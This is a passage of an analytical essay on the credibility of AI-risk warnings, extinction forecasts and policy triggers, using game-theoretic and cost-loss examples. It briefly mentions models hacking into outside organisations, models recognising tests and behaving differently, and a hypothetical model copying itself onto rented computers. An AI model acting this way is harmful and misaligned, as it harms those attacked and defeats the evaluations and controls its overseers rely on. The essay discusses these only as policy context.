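More than a dozen Republicans, however, told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). In *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings As Regulation Debate Erupts*, Prior (2026) quotes Jay Obernolte, who chairs the House AI task force, on recent "warning shots". OpenAI and Anthropic had both just reported that their models had hacked into outside organisations. Investigators can check such incidents whether or not they trust Amodei.

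Critics on the left are more likely to call the warnings advertising. The historian Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" in 2021 to describe critics who accept a company's inflated claims about its technology and merely find them frightening. Jones applies the word to the companies, arguing that they get press coverage other businesses would pay a fortune for. Jones can't tell whether a new catastrophe in the news is real or a sign that a share sale is coming, and also observes that the people issuing these warnings keep their training data secret.

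Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because heavy spending has left them short of money. Amodei has proposed that the largest firms be free to coordinate their pace, which Wimbish and Dayen describe as a step towards a cartel. Their objection deserves attention whatever Amodei's motive is, because an agreement to slow down for safety would look much like an agreement to stop competing.

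Theories about why AI companies warn of risk predict different behaviour. A company that wants publicity would talk about how powerful its own models are, one that wants to shut out rivals would lobby for expensive licences, and one that is short of cash would want everybody to slow down together. Anthropic has done something that fits each theory, so critics can always find an example, but a claim about motive is hard to test if it can explain everything a company does.

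There is also some evidence against the marketing theory. Fortune (2026) reports a complaint that Amodei has turned the public against AI, which has fed opposition to data centres and made business harder for AI companies. A warning might impress a corporate customer and also alarm people who live near a proposed data centre, so both accounts could be true, but on balance warnings are an odd way to sell software. However, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) notes that the business has grown enormously during the years of warnings, so they can't have hurt it very much.

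### Sincere people can be wrong

David Karpf, who studies political communication, rejects the claim that the warnings are only marketing. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (Karpf, 2026), he writes that the insiders mean what they say, but "just because *they* believe *it* doesn't mean *we* should believe *them*". He distrusts their conclusions because, he says, nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the rationalist movement, an online community devoted to clear thinking, whose members have talked each other into extreme views. He calls them ideologues and repeats a comparison of the movement to a cult.

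If a hundred researchers learned to worry about AI from the same blogs and friends, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred people who came to that worry independently. Still, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio made their names in neural networks long before they warned about extinction, and neither now works for an AI company. A reader who distrusts the companies could ignore everyone with a salary or shares at stake, and quite a few warnings would remain.

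Karpf also thinks the insiders want the industry to regulate itself, perhaps through accords that governments later adopt. Sacks accuses them of wanting strict government regulation. The two critics can't both be right about what Anthropic wants, though different people at the company may want different things.

In *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), published by the digital rights group Fight for the Future, the group's director, Evan Greer, says that "we can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say", but that people should believe them about the danger. She wants Congress to regulate AI companies strictly, with advice from independent experts and affected communities, and without harming open-source models or entrenching the largest firms.

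Greer's position is consistent, because a financial interest is a stronger reason to doubt the law a company proposes than to doubt its description of the hazard. If a chemical company says that its factory might explode and asks for a law that bans smaller factories, the town should inspect the factory and write its own law. But Greer goes too quickly from distrust to belief in the danger. An untrustworthy person's warning is evidence of danger only if there is some reason to think they wouldn't have given it if it were false.

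Critics of the warnings have interests too. Investors in AI startups would lose money under strict rules, and politicians who have promised growth don't want to hear that they should slow it down. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on risk assessment, advises decision-makers to expect attacks on a warner's character from people whose interests the warning threatens. It also recommends listening to experts on novel risks, insofar as they can be identified, but much of the disagreement over AI risk is about who those experts are.

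### Warnings that cost the warner something

A warning is more believable if the person who gives it loses something by doing so. Economists call such an act a costly signal. It works when a sincere person would be much more willing to accept the loss than someone who was pretending.

Suppose half of the people who warn about AI are sincere. If 90% of sincere people and 60% of insincere ones would sign an open letter, a signature raises the chance that the signer is sincere from 50% to only 60%. If 10% of sincere people and 1% of insincere ones would resign, a resignation raises it to 91%.

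Coxon left what Karpf calls a very well-paying job. Karpf reasonably doubts that Coxon gave up much, because he expects Coxon to find another well-paid job in AI safety almost at once. A resignation can also bring fame and influence, so the loss should be judged net of those gains. Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's non-criticism agreement is a stronger signal because he expected to lose his shares by refusing, although he kept them in the end.

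A resignation can leave little doubt that someone is sincere without being strong evidence that AI is dangerous. Suppose an onlooker puts the chance of serious danger at 10%. In a large company, somebody will probably be alarmed enough to quit even if there is no danger, so suppose the chance of at least one sincere resignation is 80% if the danger is real and 50% if it isn't. The resignation should then raise the onlooker's estimate from 10% to about 15%.

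Some critics said that Elon Musk warned about AI in order to win the AI race or sell products. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) argues that this accusation "falls flat" because Musk gave $10 million to AI safety two years before anyone made it. This makes too much of the gift, which does suggest that he was worried but was a tiny part of his fortune and didn't stop him from building AI himself.

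Companies have also accepted some costs. Anthropic gave up sales when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview, though potential customers also learned from the restriction how capable the model was. In September 2026 Sam Altman said OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public that year "given everything happening with safety". That delay may have been expensive, or it may have suited a company that wasn't ready for investors to examine its finances. A delay is most convincing when the company has a finished product, customers are waiting for it and rivals keep selling theirs.

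Troy Downing, a Republican congressman, told Fox News Digital that executives "crying gloom and doom" about AI could stop it "in their own shops", so "there's something else going on there".

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that each gain by arriving first but bear only part of the danger their speed creates. With illustrative numbers, three competing labs get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, whereas a common limit on how much they put into research would stretch it to 69 months. The companies in this model know about the danger and race anyway, so an executive could sincerely want a rule for everyone while refusing to stop alone.

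An executive who doesn't mean it can give the same answer, since a company gives up almost nothing by asking for a rule that binds everybody until the rule passes. Downing's test is too strict if it requires a complete stop, but it's fair to ask what a company has given up on its own.

### Why people keep quiet

Making alarming predictions may harm most individuals who do it, although the charge that AI warnings are marketing assumes that they benefit. *Crying wolf: Warning about societal risks can be reputationally risky* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants and finds that people hesitate to warn of unlikely disasters because they fear blame if nothing happens.

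In the first study, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance of a dangerous new virus within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine. Half would warn under their own names and half anonymously, and all were told that decision-makers would take the warning seriously. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in the named group and 5.25 in the anonymous group. Worry about blame averaged 4.12 and 2.90, respectively.

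The next study separated low probability from severity. Some of the 539 participants imagined a storm with a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and others imagined one with a 99% chance of killing a million. The expected number of deaths is about a million in both cases. People were more willing to give up a quarter of their monthly income to warn anonymously about the unlikely storm than about the likely one (3.67 against 3.24). Chinese participants in a repeat of the study were more willing than Americans to pay for anonymity, whichever storm they imagined.

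The researchers then turned to people whose warnings might matter:

| Participants | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 498 local policymakers in the US | A 1% chance of losing $100 million in revenue and a 99% chance of losing $1 million | More preference for an anonymous article when the loss was unlikely |
| 500 AI researchers | An unlikely, severe AI risk and a likely, smaller one that was equally important to prepare for | More worry about criticism for the unlikely risk (3.56 against 2.96) |
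| Judges and lawyers | A warning followed by the harm and one followed by nothing | The warning seemed less justified when nothing happened |

The result for judges and lawyers suggests that the fear of blame is reasonable, since even people whose job is to judge others fairly tend to think worse of a warning because of what happened afterwards.

These were mostly imagined situations, and the differences are modest, well under one point for the storm and the AI risks. Interviews suggest that something similar happens in real life. In *Public backlash against science communicators*, every participant described or suspected cases in which scientists had censored themselves after public hostility, though rarely permanently. Some participants also noticed that the most visible scientists tend to be those who can put up with sustained abuse.

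The people who warn in public aren't a representative sample of those who are worried. Caviola and colleagues found that participants were much more willing to warn once others had done so. In a simulation, the people most certain of a danger spoke first, which made it easier for the rest to speak. The first warnings a government hears will therefore tend to come from people who have unusually high estimates or are unusually untroubled by criticism, while experts who privately put the risk at 2% say nothing. A government would overestimate the danger if it listened only to the most vocal people, and underestimate it if it treated everyone else's silence as disagreement.

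Anonymous reporting would help some people speak, but it hides the information an audience uses to judge a source. The researchers suggest publishing the warner's expertise and type of employer without the name, which would preserve part of that information. They also found that a warner who had said the risk was unlikely got less blame when it didn't occur, and seemed more trustworthy. Saying how likely a risk is takes little effort, and AI researchers who give a number already do it.

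### Warnings between rivals

Companies racing each other have a further reason to doubt a rival's warning, because a lab gains ground if it persuades another to stop and do safety work. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper, describes two labs that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

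The paper's first result is that labs wait for too high a risk before acting, because they fear losing their place in the race. In an invented example, a safety project costs a lab $1 billion and prevents a disaster that would cost it $50 billion. By the villagers' cost-loss rule, the lab should act when the risk is above 2%. But if its rival doesn't act, the lab also loses a lead worth $9 billion, and the threshold rises to 20%. If both labs see a 10% risk, both would be better off acting together, yet neither wants to go first. A convincing warning that raises their estimate from 5% to 15% wouldn't make either lab act alone, because 15% is still below the threshold. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap, after the physicists' term for systems whose behaviour depends on their past.

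In the second result, a lab that discloses only its most frightening evidence makes the danger look worse, but its rival knows the evidence is selective and discounts it.

Suppose a test detects a real danger 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. A rival that thinks there is a 10% chance of danger should raise its estimate to 64% after one positive result. But suppose the rival suspects that the lab ran ten such tests and reported only the most alarming result. Even with no danger, at least one of ten independent tests would be positive 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so the same positive result should raise the rival's estimate to only 22%. If the lab in fact ran only one test, the rival has wrongly discounted its warning.

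The paper concludes that a warning is most credible to a rival that is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. A lab has little to gain from an exaggeration that its rival will soon expose. Governments without technical staff are further from being able to verify the evidence than a competing lab is, so warnings are less credible to them. The paper's simplified method for scoring early warnings might help these governments a little.

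### What verification adds

Outside verification can remove much of the doubt about motive. A buyer who distrusts a car dealer can still believe an independent mechanic, and METR's report on Anthropic carried weight for the same reason, despite the redactions. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes giving regulators their own machine-learning experts, just as central banks have staff who can examine a bank's books. Regulators could then check AI companies' claims instead of relying on self-reports.

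Even a verified warning can speed up the race. Ding (2026) notes in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* that Altman described Anthropic's presentation of Mythos as "fear-based marketing". In Ding's model, a completely true warning can also work as an advertisement. A lab finds a hazard and can publish proof of it. Defenders use the proof to protect themselves, but a rival also learns that the lab has probably built something advanced. The proof makes rushing look riskier to the rival, but learning that it may be behind makes catching up more valuable.

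An advanced lab has the most to lose if its rival speeds up, so it keeps quiet more often. Paying labs to report would bring out more warnings, but it has a side effect. Suppose 60% of labs that find a hazard are advanced. A rival's speedup costs an advanced lab 4 units and a less advanced one 2, reporting costs anything from 0 to 20, and the rival wants to speed up only if there is at least a 50% chance that the warner is advanced. Ding's formulas then give:

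| | Lab gains 4 units by warning | Lab gains 6 units by warning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an advanced lab warns | 10% | 15% |
| Chance that a less advanced lab warns | 15% | 22.5% |
| Chance that a lab which warns is advanced | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | 50% | 75% |
| Chance that a hazard leads to a warning and a speedup | 6% | 13.5% |

The extra reward produces 50% more warnings but more than doubles the number of speedups. An official who looked only at the published warnings would see more of them, all accurate and from the same mixture of labs, and might think the policy had no downside.

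Voluntary warnings look better in this model when nobody pays labs to issue them. If a lab's only gain from warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too, its warnings reduce the expected risk even after allowing for the rival's reaction, because otherwise it wouldn't issue them. A confidential channel for some reports also makes the rival less likely to speed up after each public report.

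There is some evidence that rivals watch each other this closely. Ding cites OpenAI's report that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But public records don't show whether the Mythos announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule, and rivals could also learn about the model from the benchmark scores that Anthropic published with its warning.

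Monitoring can have a similar side effect. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) describes a model in which two firms race towards disaster and each can see, after some delay, whether the other has stopped. With faster detection, a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, a little more transparency can therefore destroy an agreement to stop early, though fast enough detection restores it. If trust is low, every outcome in the model ends in disaster.

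Even good safety audits may not slow the AI race. In Gan's model, audits of the kind in the White House's September 2026 accord with AI companies leave each lab with as much to gain from moving fast as before, so none slows down.

Claims about what current AI models can do are also easier to verify than forecasts of extinction. An auditor can test whether a model can break into a server, although models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. An auditor can also check the measurements behind an estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, but no test can confirm the estimate itself. It also depends on judgements about systems that don't exist yet, so people have to decide how much to trust whoever makes them.

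## Whether uncertain forecasts should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) think governments should ignore estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that nobody has a sound way to produce or check such estimates. They accept forecasts of AI's abilities or economic effects, where a forecaster can build up a track record, but object to using an extinction estimate like "10% within ten years" to justify laws.

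### Where a probability can come from

A forecaster can estimate a risk by counting how often it happened in similar past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. A car insurer has to decide which drivers count as similar, but that choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. Human extinction by AI has no reference class. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with many deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

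Forecasters can also calculate a risk from a tested theory, as they do for asteroids. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to estimate how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI might cause a catastrophe.

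That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". People usually defend a judgement by pointing to the forecaster's record, but few people would believe a good election forecaster who announced that aliens would land next year.

They also argue that ordinary scoring can't identify a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. To be confident that the other forecaster would score better, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, or about a trillion under the Brier score.

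These huge numbers depend on the choice of questions. In their example, the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the two forecasters disagree about only one event in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. A test of only rare events would be much quicker. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance, there is only about a 5% chance that none will happen. So a judge can identify people who habitually exaggerate rare dangers, but can't tell whether they are exaggerating a particular one.

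Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of extinction risk are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and because some scoring rules impose an unlimited penalty for saying 0% and being wrong. Under such a rule, a forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or almost zero does best by saying 1%. But 1% is also the right figure to use in the cost-loss rule, so the scoring rule isn't really inflating the estimate.

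Their political argument is stronger. A government that limits what people may do owes them a reason they can examine, even though nobody has to explain their odds on a horse race. Stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, for example, would disadvantage everyone who wants to use them. Officials may also misunderstand the probabilities. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

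### What four months of argument did

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is a good test of how far people can agree on these numbers. Hadshar gives the median estimates of up to 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI kills more than 10% of people within five years** | | | |
| Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
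| AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| **AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive** | | | |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The tournament counted the lower outcome as extinction. The experts' estimate was eight times the superforecasters' for 2100 and 200 times theirs for 2030. Individual estimates differed even more. A quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12% or higher, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

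*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* reports that four months of discussion changed neither side's views much, even though participants could win money for persuading others (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Karger and colleagues think this is better explained by people looking for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs than by people patiently weighing evidence, since the right answers would not be known for decades. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

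There are also more mundane explanations. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), one participant recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may not have been typical. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement.

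An even more awkward result in the same discussion is that members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when the institute asked about extinction in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An institute employee thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect because they were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject. That is plausible, but nobody had tested it on them.

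The tournament mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the forecasts are unreliable. If governments must use one set, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the superforecasters', because trained forecasters have often beaten specialists. That advice looks worse now that the tournament's superforecasters are known to have underestimated AI's progress by more than the experts did.

But the two groups disagreed less about some questions that matter for policy. When asked to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2200 at 3% and the experts put it at 7%, a much smaller gap. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. So part of the disagreement is about how soon the danger will come.

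The tournament's organisers also asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats to humanity. Both groups gave AI the largest share. When the superforecasters divided $50 billion as if nobody had spent anything yet, they ended up putting nuclear weapons first and AI second. The organisers didn't ask whether the money would be better spent on schools or hospitals, so the answers can't settle how much a government should spend in total. They do show that people whose estimates differ by a factor of eight can agree on where extra resources should go.

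### Declining to estimate is also a bet

Ministers who refuse to use probabilities still have to decide what to do. Under the cost-loss rule, rejecting a precaution makes sense only if the risk is below some threshold, so a government that rejects one is in effect assuming that the risk is below that threshold.

Suppose a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, and each of three measures would remove a tenth of the risk. Each measure would be worth $213 billion at the superforecasters' estimate of 2.13% and $1.2 trillion at the experts' estimate of 12%.

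| Cost of the measure | Worth it at 2.13%? | Worth it at 12%? | Lowest risk that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Yes | Yes | 0.1% |
| $500 billion | No | Yes | 5% |
| $2 trillion | No | No | 20% |

The disagreement between experts and superforecasters changes only whether the $500 billion measure is worth funding. The cheapest measure, at $10 billion, is worth funding unless even the superforecasters' estimate is more than 20 times too high. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that it may well be, and nobody can prove them wrong. But a minister who rejects the $10 billion measure because the forecasts are unreliable is still acting as if the risk were below 0.1%, and no method supports that figure either.

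Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how they can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader also asked whether policies should be helpful if the risk is high as well as if it is low.

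One answer is that people who want to restrict others' freedom bear the burden of proof. This is a reasonable principle for a democracy, but it doesn't establish how large the danger is.

Defence ministries have long planned for events without agreeing on how likely they are. As Sarma and colleagues note in their RAND review, governments make detailed plans for a war over Taiwan or another attack like 9/11 even if they think either is unlikely. Planners ask whether an event is plausible, whether it would be serious and whether anyone is ready for it. Plans are also easier to justify to the public than bans, because an unused plan doesn't restrict anyone.

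Planning for one contingency can leave a country unprepared for a slightly different one. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Britain, where pandemic flu topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020. Britain's plans didn't account for people without symptoms spreading Covid-19.

Britain's security assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and any with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 averages about 1 in 20,000 a year, five times that minimum, but the two-year limit would still exclude it. A rule like this has the same effect as assigning every slow-moving danger a probability of zero, though it may look like caution about speculative numbers.

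### RAND's advice

Sarma and colleagues agree that the methods are weak, and they blame the evidence behind AGI forecasts as much as the forecasters. Tests of AI quickly become less useful for comparing models. GPT-3 scored about 43% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and many later models scored in the high 80s, with barely any difference between them. Some AIs may also have seen the questions in training. When researchers hid one of the answer options in MMLU questions, GPT-4 guessed the missing option correctly 57% of the time.

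Companies have also been too involved in the tests of their own models. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results.

The forecasting models usually come from one person or a small team, and few outsiders try to reproduce them. AI 2027's timelines model shows why this matters, since a mistake in its code went undisclosed for eight months.

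Sarma and colleagues rate how far officials can rely on different kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Rating |
|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High |
| Investment in AI | High |
| The general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates | High |
| Continued gains from larger models and more data | Medium |
| Any particular date for AGI | Low |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low |

The high ratings given to investment and to the shift in forecasts are too generous if officials count the two as separate evidence. Investors read forecasts, and forecasters watch what investors do, so the same enthusiasm can influence both.

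Officials have tended to underuse forecasts, and Sarma and colleagues think this is partly because a forecast rarely shows what a decision would change. A minister who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a new law would cut that to 5% or leave it at 20%. The researchers recommend that forecasters answer conditional questions instead, such as how the date of AGI would change under a treaty or a different level of investment.

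This problem is especially serious for estimates of extinction risk. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that an asteroid's path doesn't depend on people, so astronomers can say how likely a collision is if nobody acts. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies make it more controllable partly because customers want that, so nobody can say exactly what "doing nothing" would mean. Some tournament participants argued for low estimates because they expected governments to regulate AI successfully. A minister would be wrong to treat such an estimate as a reason not to regulate, because it already assumes regulation.

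Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts as planning scenarios and not to build policy around one date. Some measures, such as hiring technical staff and building the ability to test AI models, are worth having whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050. Others make sense only on one timeline, and officials should say so openly when they choose them.

They also think governments should base different policies on different evidence. Security rules should depend on what AI can do in the laboratory, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Governments can wait for signs of job losses before helping workers, but they need to set up the retraining schemes and unemployment insurance years earlier. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts.

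This is sensible, though it suits a government that has time. Sarma and colleagues admit that if the shortest forecasts are right, many of their preparations won't be ready. Their review also became outdated quickly. Early in 2026 they described AI as well below expert level on FrontierMath, and by September the top score was 94%.

### Commitments made in advance

Policymakers often have to choose between acting on weak evidence, which may produce useless or harmful rules, and waiting for proof, which may come only when an accident happens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". The evidence is also hard to keep up to date. Sarma and colleagues note that the report's first edition needed two updates in late 2025 because AI was improving too fast for an annual review.

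Warnings about acting too late tend to be more vivid than warnings about acting too hastily. If a dangerous model escapes, everyone will know that the government failed to prepare, but nobody will count the companies and research projects that a rule discouraged people from starting. Sarma and colleagues point out that the fear of being too late can justify almost any amount of spending, so it isn't enough on its own to justify a particular policy.

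If-then commitments are an attempt to get around the dilemma. A company or government states in advance that it will take a specific step if an AI shows a particular dangerous ability, so nobody has to predict when the ability will appear. Several AI companies have voluntarily adopted rules of this kind. OpenAI's framework, for example, calls for stronger safeguards when a model reaches a given level of danger.

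Mengesha and colleagues describe the weaknesses of the companies' versions. Thresholds differ considerably between companies, outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one, and a company worried about its rivals will be tempted to continue even if its model has. Governments could verify and enforce the commitments, but they would need to know beforehand who would act and with what powers. For instance, if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers, some agency would have to detect it and have the legal authority to order the computers' owners to shut it down.

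RAND's reviewers are more cautious. They want triggers, or observable events that make officials reconsider their plans, and suggest two: AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. But they warn against triggers that set off a policy automatically. It's hard to define a good threshold in advance, people will argue about what it means when AI crosses it, and the right response may depend on circumstances nobody foresaw. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests designed to last for years, and none of these events changed policy dramatically on its own.

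That history can also support the opposite conclusion. Perhaps officials didn't react because nobody had committed them to doing anything. A government can reduce both problems by making the first response automatic but limited and temporary, and requiring a new decision for anything more drastic.

### A trigger for short and long timelines

Suppose a government begins spending $300 million a year on preparation at the start of 2027. It hires people who can test AI, requires AI companies to report confidentially how much AI speeds up their research, and passes laws granting the emergency powers it might need.

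The law names an independent evaluator. If the evaluator's central estimate is that a company is progressing at least twice as fast as it would without AI, the company must protect its models better against theft and stop using its newest model for AI research while the government tests it. These restrictions take up to three months to impose and end after 90 days unless lawmakers renew them.

Suppose such restrictions cost $10 billion a year while in force, and a government with no preparation would take two years to pass a law and hire staff. The table shows how this policy compares with two simpler ones, depending on when AI reaches the threshold. It gives each policy's cost up to that point and how long the government then takes to act.

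| Policy | Threshold reached at the start of 2028 | Threshold reached at the start of 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | $10 billion, no delay | $130 billion, no delay |
| Wait, then legislate | No cost, 24 months' delay | No cost, 24 months' delay |
| Prepare and set a trigger | $0.3 billion, 3 months' delay | $3.9 billion, 3 months' delay |

The trigger does reasonably well on both timelines. Each false alarm would bring 90 days of restrictions and cost about $2.5 billion. Even with three false alarms before 2040, the trigger's total cost would be $11.4 billion, less than a tenth of the cost of restricting from the start.

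The law's main weakness is that this speedup is hard to measure. In November 2026 the AI 2027 team estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress 1.7 times, just below the threshold. METR's ranges were so wide that an opponent of the law could have argued for a much lower figure and a supporter for one well above 2. The law therefore has to specify whose estimate counts and give that evaluator the right to inspect a company's data, since a company that expects restrictions has a reason to report a low number.

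Three months may also be too slow. In the AI 2027 story, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence within a year. The government could lower the threshold from 2 to 1.5, but then it would get more false alarms, as tornado forecasters do when they try to miss fewer storms. If the danger comes before the testers have started work, the policy is no better than waiting. Someone who believes the November forecasts has good reason to prefer immediate restrictions.

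Narayanan and Kapoor might still object. The trigger depends on something people can measure rather than on a probability of extinction, but a government that restricts AI at that point is assuming that very fast AI research is dangerous, and it would have to defend that assumption to the public.

### Testing a policy against a story

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes another test. Anyone who recommends a policy should try to write a plausible, detailed story in which the policy makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether everyone in the story is acting in their own interests. If nobody can write such a story, something is probably wrong with the policy.

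One of its examples is a law that makes AI companies liable for the harm they cause. In the AI 2027 scenario, an American company has an AI that speeds up its research fiftyfold, but the company doesn't know whether it can trust the AI. A Chinese rival is two months behind. The threat of a lawsuit does little to help the company decide whether to shut the AI down, because a shutdown would mean losing the race and a disaster might leave nobody to sue.

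The trigger policy fails in the same story. If the American company stops using its best AI for 90 days and its rival is two months behind, the rival takes the lead. A shorter pause would help, and so would an agreement with China. In the AI Futures Project's own plan, the US and China agree to pause, but its writers realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. They added a crash programme to develop it. The invented government above should probably spend some of its $300 million on this technology too.

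The method found a real flaw, but its results depend on who writes the story. Liability looks useless in a story about a runaway AI and much better in one about criminals who misuse a company's product. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this and also acknowledges that a writer can become too attached to one scenario. It recommends policies that would work in many plausible futures.

Governments can get a wider range of scenarios from people who have no policy to promote. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from GO-Science, the British government's science office, describes five possible futures that officials can use to test their assumptions. GO-Science built them from six major uncertainties and left out any new action by the British government, so that officials could add a policy and ask what it would change.

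Mengesha and colleagues asked which government abilities would help in the largest number of scenarios. They used four kinds of threat, including loss of control and AI-assisted cyberattacks, and aimed for eight contrasting scenarios for each. Getting institutions to act together and working with other countries came near the top under almost every way of choosing priorities. The exception was a rule that counted only measures able to stop a crisis by themselves, which put the ability to contain an AI already in use first. If the main result is right, a government can start improving coordination at home and abroad before it agrees on the odds.

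The result is tentative, because the researchers assigned the ratings themselves and covered only 13 of 65 abilities. It's also unsurprising that coordination is useful in most emergencies. The exception may be more informative, since a government that funded only the abilities useful in every emergency could coordinate well but be unable to switch anything off.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

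Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI can affect what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began in the 1960s as an observation about how fast computer chips were improving. Chipmakers then used it to plan their research, because a company that fell behind that pace expected to lose to its rivals. Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon could have a similar effect by attracting money and talent. They could also delay AGI if they frightened governments into slowing its development.

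The best-known forecast of this kind is *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner extended the trends in computing power and software efficiency and found it plausible that AGI would arrive by 2027. He expected AI to then automate AI research and produce superintelligence within a few years. He argued that whoever had superintelligence first would gain an overwhelming military advantage, so the US had to stay ahead of China and stop it from stealing American AI. He also expected the US government to take charge of AI development by about 2028, as it did with the atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner later started an investment fund based on his view of AI.

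He also argued on safety grounds that a country with a comfortable lead could slow down at the most dangerous moment without being overtaken, while one with a rival close behind could not. The 90-day pause above shows why this is a serious point. But if China responds to an American race by racing harder, the United States may never gain a comfortable lead.

Whether a forecast of a race helps to cause one depends on what each country stands to gain. Suppose two countries each choose whether to race or hold back, and they value the results like this:

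| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

If a country thinks the other will race with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3(1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth 2(1 − *p*) + *p*. Racing is better only when *p* is above 50%. Suppose both countries start at 40%, so both hold back and get 3. Then both read an influential essay and raise their estimates to 60%. Both now race and get 1, which makes the essay's forecast look accurate even though the essay caused the race.

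If the payoff for racing alone is 4 instead of 2, racing is the better choice whatever the other country does. In that case the forecast doesn't cause either country to race, and a country that ignores it loses. The argument for racing China therefore depends heavily on how much a country would gain by winning alone. Someone who thinks the winner would probably lose control of its own AI should assign a low value to that gain.

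The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom the AI Futures Project quotes, asks "Then what?" about winning the race to AGI. Suppose the US reaches AGI first and China is a year behind. The US could sabotage Chinese AI projects, threaten to bomb them, sell China the technology, or enjoy a year of fast growth until China catches up. People who want to win the race need an answer, because some of these choices risk a war and others give the advantage away.

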